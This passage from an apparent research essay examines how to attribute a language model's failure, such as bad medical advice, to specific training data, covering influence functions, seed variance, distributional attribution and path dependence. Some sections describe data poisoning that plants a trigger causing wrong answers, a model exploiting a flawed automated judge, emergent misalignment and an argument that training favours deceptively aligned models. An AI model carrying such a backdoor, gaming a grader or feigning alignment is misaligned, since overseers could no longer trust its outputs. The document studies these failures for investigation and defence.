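$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the finished weights, $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved, and $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the other two terms. In words, one pushes the finished model to do worse on $z$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. Influence functions matched this quantity with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 on the same five networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this reading for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it.

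Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores, which estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, are good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. But the scores are weak evidence that the model would not have failed without the posts. If the posts started a bad habit early in training and later data reinforced it, a small adjustment to the finished model might leave the habit in place, even though a model that had never seen the posts would not have developed it. An investigator who cites influence scores for a historical claim needs separate evidence that, in the case at hand, adjusting the finished model would have the same effect as training without the posts.

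### Defining the failure and the change

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the point. It defines the influence of an example by three choices, any of which changes the question if it is changed: the behavior one measures, the intervention on the example, and the counterfactual training process that turns the intervention into a new model.

They tested this on a regularized logistic regression model, which has a single best solution, so its results don't depend on a seed. Even there, the exactly calculated ranking of training examples changed when they measured the raw score of an answer instead of the loss, or removed an example instead of increasing its weight. The ranking after one training step was almost unrelated to the ranking after full re-optimization. So disagreement between two attribution methods doesn't prove that either is wrong.

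Attribution results can depend on how the behavior is measured. People recognize a failure in a conversation, such as advice to stop taking medication, but MAGIC and similar methods need a number that changes smoothly with the weights, usually the loss on a whole response. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on science questions that included poisoned examples, which taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. One attribution method found the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.87 when it measured the score of the answer token, but only 0.48 when it measured the loss on the full response. Removing the top 10% of examples in the more accurate ranking and retraining cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 81% to about 5%.

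In the medication case, most of the words in a bad answer are ordinary medical prose. A score based on the whole answer might therefore identify documents that taught the model to write about medicine, so an investigator would do better to measure the probability of the harmful recommendation.

### When the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cases so far, the later training data depend on what happened earlier. If one update had gone differently, the model would have responded differently afterwards and so learned from different examples.

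Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions about such an update. The first is how the final model would have changed if all the later data had stayed as recorded. The second is how it would have changed if only the history up to that update had stayed the same and the changed model had collected new data. Rege uses a learner that chooses twice between two options to prove that the two answers can have opposite signs.

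In a numerical example of his setup, both options always pay a reward, and the learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing option 1. It chooses option 1, which raises that chance to 50%, then chooses it again and ends at 95%. The update rule gives a bigger boost to a choice that was less likely, so if the learner had not learned from the first reward but the second choice stayed as recorded, it would have ended at 99%. On this reading, the first reward made option 1 slightly less likely. But without the first reward, the learner would have had only a 25% chance of making that second choice. Averaged over the second choices it might have made, its final chance of picking option 1 is 50% with the first reward and 28% without it, so the first reward made option 1 much more likely.

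Rege also proves that recorded data can't settle the second question in general, even if we know how the learner would have changed on every possible record. The data can settle it under certain conditions, chiefly that the learner affects later data only through its own choices, that the probabilities of those choices are known, and that the original learner could have made the same choices. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule seems to come close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot that learns from users does not, since users may change what they ask in response to its answers. If updates are small enough and no choice ever becomes nearly certain, the two questions have almost the same answer.

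Fixing the random draws makes the second question determinate for a single run, but the developer needs the draws themselves, not just a record of what the model did. Suppose the software picks option 1 whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the learner's current chance of choosing it. If the second number was 0.2, the learner would have chosen option 1 even without the first reward, and would have ended at 99%. If it was 0.4, the learner would have switched to option 2 and ended at 4%. The original run looks the same in both cases. For a language model, changing a single token also changes the context for every later draw, so the rest of the response may have little in common with the recorded one.

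## The view that causal claims should be about the training procedure

Even with an exact answer about the failed run, the developer doesn't know what to expect from the next one. Sellam and colleagues separate the artifact, which is one trained checkpoint, from the procedure that produced it. They treat pretraining as a random process and each checkpoint as one draw from the models that process could have produced. A test of one checkpoint supports conclusions only about that checkpoint. The claim that the posts make bad medical advice more likely is about how the posts shift the distribution of models, so testing it requires several runs with the posts and several without.

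Researchers seldom train the same configuration with many seeds. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, uses one seed per configuration because of the cost and uses the compute to tune settings instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters and notes that such repetition is uncommon at this scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, accepts a single seed for some measurements but not for claims about the effect of a change in training.

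Repeating an experiment with different random seeds can show which results come from the training procedure rather than from a particular run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on an artificial language before they see ordinary text. On three seeds, the average gain on ordinary tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with one run could have reported that the method either helped or hurt grammar performance.

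### The MultiBERTs

Researchers have published thousands of papers on BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. Most of those papers used a few public checkpoints, so it was hard to know whether a finding was about BERT's design or about one training run. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Each run took two million steps and about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

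On most benchmarks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 retrained versions. It beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Chance alone may not explain these two differences, because the researchers could not get the exact original data and changed some settings.

After the 25 models were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, those from different pretraining seeds gave the same answer on 90.1% of ordinary test examples but 81.9% of examples designed to defeat a common shortcut. Accuracy on the shortcut examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

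### The Multi-Bootstrap

Let $L(s)$ be the score that the model from seed $s$ would get on an unlimited supply of test items. The quantity of interest is the average over all seeds, $\theta=\mathbb{E}_S[L(S)]$. With $n_s$ trained models and a finite test, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\hat L(S_j),$$

where $\hat L$ is the score on the items actually used. The estimate can be off because the seeds were unusual, because the test items were, or both. Sellam and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap:

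1. Draw $n_s$ seeds at random from those available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others drop out.
2. Draw the same number of test items as before in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times. The spread of the averages shows roughly how far $\hat\theta$ may be from $\theta$.

For example, suppose the developer trains three models with the forum posts and asks each of them four medical questions. A 1 marks bad advice:

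| | Question A | Question B | Question C | Question D | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Seed 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Seed 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The average failure rate is 50%. One resample might consist of seeds 1, 1 and 3 and questions A, C, C and D. The failure rates are then 75%, 75% and 25%, which average 58%. Another resample, with seeds 2, 2 and 3 and questions B, C, D and D, gives an average of 8%. Three models and four questions are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the method's guarantee only holds for large numbers of both.

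To test whether the posts cause the failures, the developer also needs models trained without them. Suppose that without the posts, seeds 1, 2 and 3 have failure rates of 50%, 0% and 25%, each 25 points lower than with the posts. A paired analysis uses the same seeds on both sides of each resample, so if the questions are held fixed, every resample gives a difference of exactly 25 points. An unpaired analysis draws the seeds for each side separately, and the difference is then zero in about 7% of resamples and reversed in about 4%. The share of resamples with a reversed difference is used as the p-value.

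Pairing helps only if something carries over from one model to its partner. In the paired studies of Sellam and colleagues, both models start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Two runs from scratch can have little in common even when they share a seed number. Sellam and colleagues treat such runs as unpaired, which is cautious as long as seeds that do well in one group of models don't tend to do badly in the other.

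### Gender bias in 25 models

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse told the patient that she would be late", a biased system might link "she" to the nurse because most nurses are women. The test covers 60 occupations. Its bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the system's gender leaning and the gender balance in US labor statistics.

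The argument begins with a puzzle about single checkpoints. One model has a bias score of 0.35, and further training on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns lowers it to 0.25. A new model trained on such text from the start scores 0.3, so the full treatment appears to work less well than the partial one.

To measure the effect of swapping pronouns, the researchers continued training each of the 25 models for 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns, and trained another 25 from scratch on such text. They then built five pronoun systems on each model. Without the treatment, accuracy was nearly the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. After the additional training, they ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Because these ranges overlap, someone comparing one untreated model with one treated model from another seed could have concluded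 that swapping pronouns increases bias. In the paired analysis, the average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001) and the score fell for most seeds, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Training on swapped pronouns from scratch gave an even lower average, 0.192 against 0.256, which is the opposite of what the puzzle suggested, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). When the researchers resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value fell to 0.005. Many training runs therefore don't make up for testing on a small set of occupations.

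The most useful result for investigators comes from comparing two untreated models that had the same training data. The researchers built 25 pronoun systems on each and found average bias scores of 0.368 and 0.571. This gap of 0.203 is larger than the treatment's average effect of 0.162. If the models had been trained on different data, an investigator might easily have blamed the data for the gap.

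Pretraining seeds don't always matter this much. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues (2021) that in suites like this one, changing the pretraining seed adds less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. For the bias score, though, most of the variation came from pretraining.

Newer and larger models can also vary in one respect and not in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the experimenters tried. Yet all three models wrote all their reasoning in Greek, as intended. One run would have been enough to show which language the model reasoned in, but not to detect small changes in accuracy.

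### Influence on the whole distribution

Comparing averages can miss part of what a training example does. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define an example's influence as the change it makes to the distribution of outcomes across runs. Let $\mu_D$ be the distribution of models that training on dataset $D$ can produce, and let $m$ be a measurement of a model's behavior, such as its rate of bad advice. The measurement then has its own distribution across runs, written $m_\#\mu_D$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is

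$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(m_\#\mu_D \,\|\, m_\#\mu_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $D\setminus z$ is the dataset without $z$ and $\Delta$ is some measure of how much two distributions differ. If $X$ is the outcome of a run with the example and $Y$ the outcome of a run without it, three options are:

| Version | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | $\mathbb{E}(X)-\mathbb{E}(Y)$ | the change in the average outcome |
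| Variance influence | $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$ | how much more runs differ once the example is gone |
| Wasserstein influence | $\mathcal{W}_2(X,Y)$ | how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other |

The Wasserstein version matches the outcomes with and without the example so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible, then takes the square root of that average. Suppose that with the forum posts, every run gives bad advice 30% of the time. Without them, half of the runs never do and the other half do so 60% of the time. The average is 30% in both cases, so the mean influence of the posts is zero. But each outcome differs from its match by 30 points, so the Wasserstein influence is 30 points. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the posts don't matter, although removing them would eliminate bad advice in half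 of all runs and double its rate in the other half.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a real example of this in a small regression task, where networks fit a curve to a few points. Removing the point $x_{30}$ changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing $x_{31}$ changed the average only modestly, but it made predictions from different runs spread out sharply, and $x_{31}$ was the most influential point by the Wasserstein measure.

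The choice of measure also mattered on two other small tasks, where random tenths of the data were removed and the model was retrained 50 times for each subset. The subsets were ranked by influence under each measure, and the top 10% of each ranking were compared. The mean and Wasserstein rankings shared 47% of these subsets on a concrete-strength task and 54% on a handwritten-digit task. The mean and variance rankings shared 8% and 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

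Retraining this often is feasible only for small models. The alternative is to train several models on the full data and use unrolled differentiation to estimate what each would have been without the example. Ilyas and Engstrom use the same calculation in MAGIC to estimate the exact counterpart of one model, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a method only has to match the distribution of retrained models.

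They apply this argument to the old finding that attribution methods fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. On the Concrete dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to zero for single runs. It approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the runs with and without the example had independent seeds. So the method had captured a real effect that was tiny compared with the variation between runs. Seeing what a single example does would therefore require training hundreds of models, and a batch of forum posts might be just as hard to study if its effect is small.

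*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) had already found that noise often hides the effect of one training example. The researchers removed individual images from tiny training sets and compared 50 checkpoints trained with the image to 50 trained without it. With random initial weights, the average p-value for an effect was 0.33 on handwritten digits and 0.69 on photographs. When they fixed the initial weights and varied only the batches, the average p-value fell to 0.025 on the digits but only to 0.49 on the photographs. Some pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs.

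### When runs split into two groups

An average over training runs is especially misleading when the runs fall into two groups. An average score of 70% could mean that every model is right 70% of the time, or that 70% of the models are always right and the rest are always wrong.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to get "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The questions in the training data fit both rules, so a model could learn either. The researchers trained 80 models for each setting, each with a different random seed, and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. Models with three layers scored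 around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

The training data changed how many models ended up in each group. The researchers varied the share of other sentences whose structure favors the correct rule. When this share was 10%, some models scored 0% and others 80 to 100%. Raising the share made models more likely to learn the correct rule, but even at 100% some runs learned the wrong one. In that experiment, the data affected how likely a run was to fail but did not determine whether a particular run would fail.

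They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Chinese language model. Eighty full pretraining runs would have cost too much, so they randomly reset the model's last layers 80 times and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The two groups also appeared in the loss, which changes smoothly, so marking each answer right or wrong didn't create the split. A model three times as large didn't split at 10%, but it did with fewer questions in the mix. Resetting a few layers may not produce the same variation as a full rerun, so the exact shares probably don't carry over to pretraining.

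A split like this makes a single comparison between two runs very unreliable. Suppose 70% of runs with the forum posts fail and 30% of runs without them do. If the developer trains one model of each kind with independent seeds, there is a 49% chance that only the model with the posts fails, a 42% chance that both models do the same thing, and a 9% chance that only the model without the posts fails. Variance influence would not detect this effect, because a 70–30 split has the same variance as a 30–70 split. The developer would do best to report the share of runs that fail with and without the posts, along with how badly they fail.

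Scores can also differ between training runs because of chance variation in the test. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes robot-arm models trained with different seeds. For one type of model, the seeds differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. But the same checkpoint also got different scores when retested, and with ten trials per score, two scores had to differ by about six successes before chance became an unlikely explanation.

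Developers don't release a model picked at random from all their training runs. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight small language models differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached similar quality, and the experimenters excluded the other three as broken. A developer would be unlikely to release a broken model, so a failure rate that includes such runs can be wrong for released models.

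### The objection that people ask about one model

If a patient stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice, the patient, any court that hears the case, and any engineer who has to explain the failure will want to know about that chatbot, not about the other models the developer might have trained.

Statisticians know this problem from lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Whether aspirin would help Ann's headache is a question about the effects of a cause, which experiments on groups of people are good at answering. Whether aspirin is the reason her headache went away is a question about the cause of an effect, the kind courts mostly ask. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2014) explains that group data can typically only put bounds on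 the answer to the second kind of question. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), some uncertainty remains even with the best possible data.

One reply is that courts also need to know about the distribution of possible models. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, argue that legal scholars focus too much on individual decisions and error rates, and that looking at the range of possible models can strengthen the analysis of a single case. They cite experiments in which models trained with identical code and the same software seed still varied by up to 12.6% on measures of fairness. In some cases, one model met a US legal standard for fairness while another violated it. A court that examines only the released model can't tell whether its developer had a reliable procedure or got lucky. This reply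 seems right for judging whether the developer was careless, since developers choose the procedure but not the random draws. It doesn't settle whether the forum posts caused this patient's harm.

Cooper and colleagues also raise a difficulty with relying on failure rates. Some of the variation comes from hardware and software and follows no known probability distribution, so strictly speaking, a failure rate from reruns on one set of machines might not hold on another.

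Nguyen and colleagues reply more directly that, even if the investigator holds the failed model fixed, training without the posts could have produced many different models. On this view, the investigator should compare the failed model with a distribution of alternatives. Ilyas and Engstrom would instead reuse the failed run's random draws when training without the posts, which leaves a single alternative.

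The reply is mostly convincing for engineers. If they plan to retrain, they need to know what a change to the data will do across seeds. If they want to repair the existing model, they can try the repair on that model, much as Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their checkpoints. Success would show that the repair works, but not what caused the problem. The view is less useful to the patient, because reruns can show how much the posts raised the chance of a model that gives such advice, but not whether this model would have given it without them.

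## The view that serious failures recur whichever run is drawn

Failure rates leave the patient's question open only if chance has a large effect on whether a run fails. Suppose that 99% of runs with the forum posts give the bad medical advice and 1% of runs without them do. At most 1 in 99 of the failed runs would have failed without the posts too, so "without the posts, it would not have happened" is very likely true of any one of them.

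There is some reason to expect serious failures to recur across runs. Each update moves the model towards higher reward or lower error, and if the reward has a flaw, a model that exploits it scores higher than one that doesn't. This pressure is the same in every run, so chance mainly affects whether a run finds the exploit. If each response has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it, practically every run will find it within a million responses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a deliberately flawed automated judge that accepted any answer written outside the required box. The model began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Similarly, OpenAI's goblins reappeared in GPT-5.5, which started training before the company had found their cause.

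But a failure can recur in every run that includes the posts even if the posts don't cause it. If a reward for agreeing with users is enough to produce the bad advice, every run without the posts will fail too. So the developer still needs a run without the posts.

### Calibrated chaos

Evidence that randomness matters little comes from image classifiers. For *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) trained about 350,000 of them and concluded that variance between runs is "harmless and inevitable". The main experiment repeated the same training 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

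Jordan split the test images into two halves to find out whether the lucky runs had produced better models. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage did not carry over to new images.

The reason is that the models made their errors almost independently. A later version of the paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives the example of one image that 36.2% of runs classified correctly and another that 60.7% did. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If all errors were independent, test accuracy would behave like the average of 10,000 biased coin flips. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. The variance beyond what coin flips would produce then estimates how much the models really differ:

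$$\sigma^2_{\text{true}}\approx\sigma^2_{\text{test}}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Coin flips alone would give test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 points across runs, and the observed value was 0.149. For fully trained models, Jordan estimated that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. After just four passes through the training data, the estimate was 0.52 points, and the runs that scored higher on the test set really were better.

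Jordan calls the variation on a finite test inevitable because of a property called calibration. Take a task with two classes, cats and dogs, and collect the test images that a share $q$ of runs label "cat". If the procedure is calibrated, a share $q$ of those images really are cats. A random run gets such an image wrong if it labels a dog "cat" or a cat "dog", which has probability

$$(1-q)q+q(1-q)=2q(1-q).$$

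Whether a run gets one particular image right is a coin flip with variance $q(1-q)$, exactly half the error rate. The variance of the score on $n$ images is therefore about

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})\approx\frac{\text{average error}}{2n}.$$

With 10% error on 10,000 images, the standard deviation across runs is 0.22 points even if all the models are equally good. Runs could all get the same score only if they in effect agreed on every image, and a calibrated procedure whose runs always agree makes no mistakes. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and it fit almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$).

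The formula has no term for real differences between models. It therefore explains why equally good models get different scores, but only the measurements showed that these models are equally good.

Ordinary accuracy varies little between runs, which makes large effects easier to detect. If removing some data lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by a full point, one run with the data and one without are usually enough to rule out chance, because the difference between two identically trained models has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

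### Unfamiliar inputs

Jordan also trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger photo collection, and tested them on images increasingly unlike the training data:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test photos | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, new photos collected in a similar way | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
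| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

The later version of the paper cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that could explain this pattern. In a simple linear model, training doesn't change the weights on features that never appear in the training data, so those weights keep their initial values. They have no effect until an input contains those features.

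A quarter of a point is small compared with the failures that lead to investigations, but fine-tuning can be much less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. In the later version of the paper, Jordan lists unstable training and unfamiliar inputs as exceptions and no longer calls the variance harmless in the title.

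Later studies have found both test noise and real differences between training runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) classifies problems by difficulty using 32 sampled responses per problem. Two classifications from the same checkpoint disagreed about 81% as much as classifications from models with different training seeds, so most of the apparent effect of the seed was noise. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), by contrast, retraining an image generator changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model did. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) is consistent with Jordan's account of unfamiliar inputs. A speech model's error rate varied between seeds by 1.1% of its mean on easy recordings similar to the training data, but by 18.6% on recordings from another source, where the seed that had done best on the easy recordings did worst.

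### Path dependence

Two equally accurate models may still have learned different solutions. AI alignment researchers discuss this under the name of path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of training. They describe two extremes:

| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
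|---|---|---|
| Early training | what the network learns first strongly affects the result | the order of learning doesn't matter |
| Late training | broad properties of the model stay about the same | broad properties often change drastically |
| Repeated runs | differ in what they learn | end up very similar, even with slightly different setups |

Path dependence could be high if a mechanism the network learns early already handles part of the task, leaving little error to drive the learning of a better one. It could be low if networks often go through changes like grokking, in which a network that has memorized its examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training. Such a change could erase differences that arose by chance early in training.

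Hebbar and Hubinger argue that high path dependence makes safety checks in the middle of training more reliable, while low path dependence makes results more consistent across laboratories. The same reasoning applies to finding the cause of a failure. If path dependence is high, a rerun may turn out differently, so the investigator should search saved checkpoints for the point where the failure began. If it is low, a rerun is good evidence even when some details differ. An early accident is then an unlikely cause, and a sound checkpoint from halfway through training is weak evidence about the final model.

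They leave open whether consistency over time trades off with consistency between runs. They imagine an agent that learns the wrong goal in half of all runs, and ask whether one could pause training and predict which goal the agent will end up with. If so, an investigator could identify when the failure arose within one run, even though reruns produce different goals.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger considers models that behave well in training only as a means to other goals. He analyzes high and low path dependence separately and concludes that training favors such models in both cases. If he is right, this failure would be common in either case, but his argument is theoretical and doesn't give a failure rate.

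One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited induction heads as evidence against path dependence. These parts of a language model, which help it continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs. Another commenter expected the degree of path dependence to differ between training procedures, and noted that low path dependence is hard to establish because two models would have to behave alike on practically every input.

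Later experiments give low path dependence some support. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks and finds that both learn the same features but encode them differently. Fehlauer and colleagues found that their larger language models became more alike late in training, and that predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. The weaker convergence on rare words is less reassuring about failures that appear only in unusual conversations.

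The most relevant test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fit the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, and the apparent advantages shrank as they evaluated more responses. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached different solutions that all cause misalignment, but that would not weaken the claim that the advice caused it. Because all the runs started from the same model, the experiment doesn't test the effects of randomness in pretraining.

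*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If so, the failure might recur under every seed but disappear when someone reformats the examples. An investigator who replaced the bad advice with differently formatted text could wrongly conclude that the change in content removed the failure.

### How finely to describe the failure

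Whether a failure recurs also depends on its description. Suppose a developer tests models on 1,000 conversations about medication, and each model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same conversation. In any one conversation, 30% of runs with the forum posts give bad advice, compared with 10% of runs without them. If the errors are independent, as they nearly were in Jordan's experiment, the two descriptions below give very different results:

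| Description of the failure | Runs with the posts | Runs without the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives bad advice in more than 200 of the 1,000 conversations | practically all | practically none |
| Gives bad advice in Ann's conversation | 30% | 10% |

A run with the posts gives bad advice in 300 conversations on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the chance of a run falling to 200 is less than one in a billion. The developer can say that the model would not have given bad advice so often without the posts. Ann can't get a similar answer about her own conversation, because most other runs with the posts would not have given her bad advice, and some runs without them would have.

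The broad description works only because the errors are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of runs with the posts give bad advice in every conversation and the rest never do. The rate in Ann's conversation is still 30%, but now the broad failure is also missing from 70% of runs. Jordan's paper has a formula for this, in which $e_1(h)$ and $e_2(h)$ record whether model $h$ gets two randomly chosen inputs wrong:

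$$\mathrm{Var}_h(\text{true error of }h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_h(e_1(h),e_2(h))\big].$$

The overall error rate varies between runs only to the extent that errors tend to occur together. A new habit, such as always agreeing with the user, could link errors across thousands of conversations, so investigators can't assume that the independence Jordan found for photos also holds for such a habit.

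Results for real models also depend on whether behavior is described broadly or narrowly. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned a language model with five seeds to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Average accuracy was 68.4% and differed by only a few points between seeds, yet pairs of models gave different answers to an average of 21% of the questions. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), a follow-up to Jordan's work, compares models' confidence because models with the same number of correct answers can make different decisions. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse but had little effect on which prompts they failed on.

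When a model is trained on a flawed reward, we can ask broadly whether it cheats or more narrowly how it cheats. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* therefore scores predictions about which loophole a run exploits first separately from predictions about whether it exploits a given loophole at all.

Almost any failure will recur across runs if the investigator describes it broadly enough. Every model "sometimes gives bad advice", but no batch of training posts is responsible for that. The description should be as specific as the harm that prompted the investigation, and the investigator should choose it before seeing the reruns.

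### Evidence that would refute recurrence

Whether a failure recurs has to be tested for each behavior, since the answer can differ within one model. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish language model whose training data lacked whole classes of examples. Adding them raised its score on one refusal test from 34 to 64 out of 64, and gains of this kind held across seeds. But on a test of how the model describes its identity, three seeds with identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials, a spread too wide to attribute to chance in the trials. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some of a model's cognitive biases were consistent across three seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

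Emergent misalignment doesn't recur in every model either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Compared with versions fine-tuned on secure code, two models were significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Those three were also more misaligned with the other seed, though not significantly, so the non-significant results don't show that the effect was absent.

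Sound models from the same procedure would be clearer evidence against recurrence, if the developer samples enough responses from each to rule out test noise. Suppose someone claims that at least 95% of runs would show a failure. If five reruns produce two sound models, the claim is probably wrong, because two or more would appear at most about 2% of the time if it were true. One sound model would not be enough to reject the claim. Five failures would not confirm it either, since a failure rate of 55% produces five in a row about 5% of the time.

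It would also count against recurrence if runs split into two groups, as the grammar models of Zhao and colleagues did. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports such a split for a computer-use agent. On the hardest task, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80, but the experiment used only ten seeds.

The seriousness of a failure doesn't make it more likely to recur across training runs. Developers test models before release, and a failure that occurs in every run is easier to catch than one that occurs in only a few. Failures that occur in only a few runs may therefore make up a larger share of the failures that reach users than of those that training produces.

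## How much skills and generalization vary between runs

A developer can catch an occasional failure before release only if a test reveals it, and ordinary accuracy tests often miss the differences between runs that result from underspecification.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

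On ordinary test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Every model was right on 66% of the examples, and every model was wrong on another 5%.

The researchers then used sentences built to expose a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of an earlier one usually follows from it. A model that relies on this will conclude from "the nurse saw the clerk" that the clerk saw the nurse. On sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%. The spread also depended on the kind of sentence:

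| First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse behind the clerk saw the guards. | The guards saw the clerk. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The nurse saw the clerk. | The clerk saw the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The nurse was seen by the clerk. | The nurse saw the clerk. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

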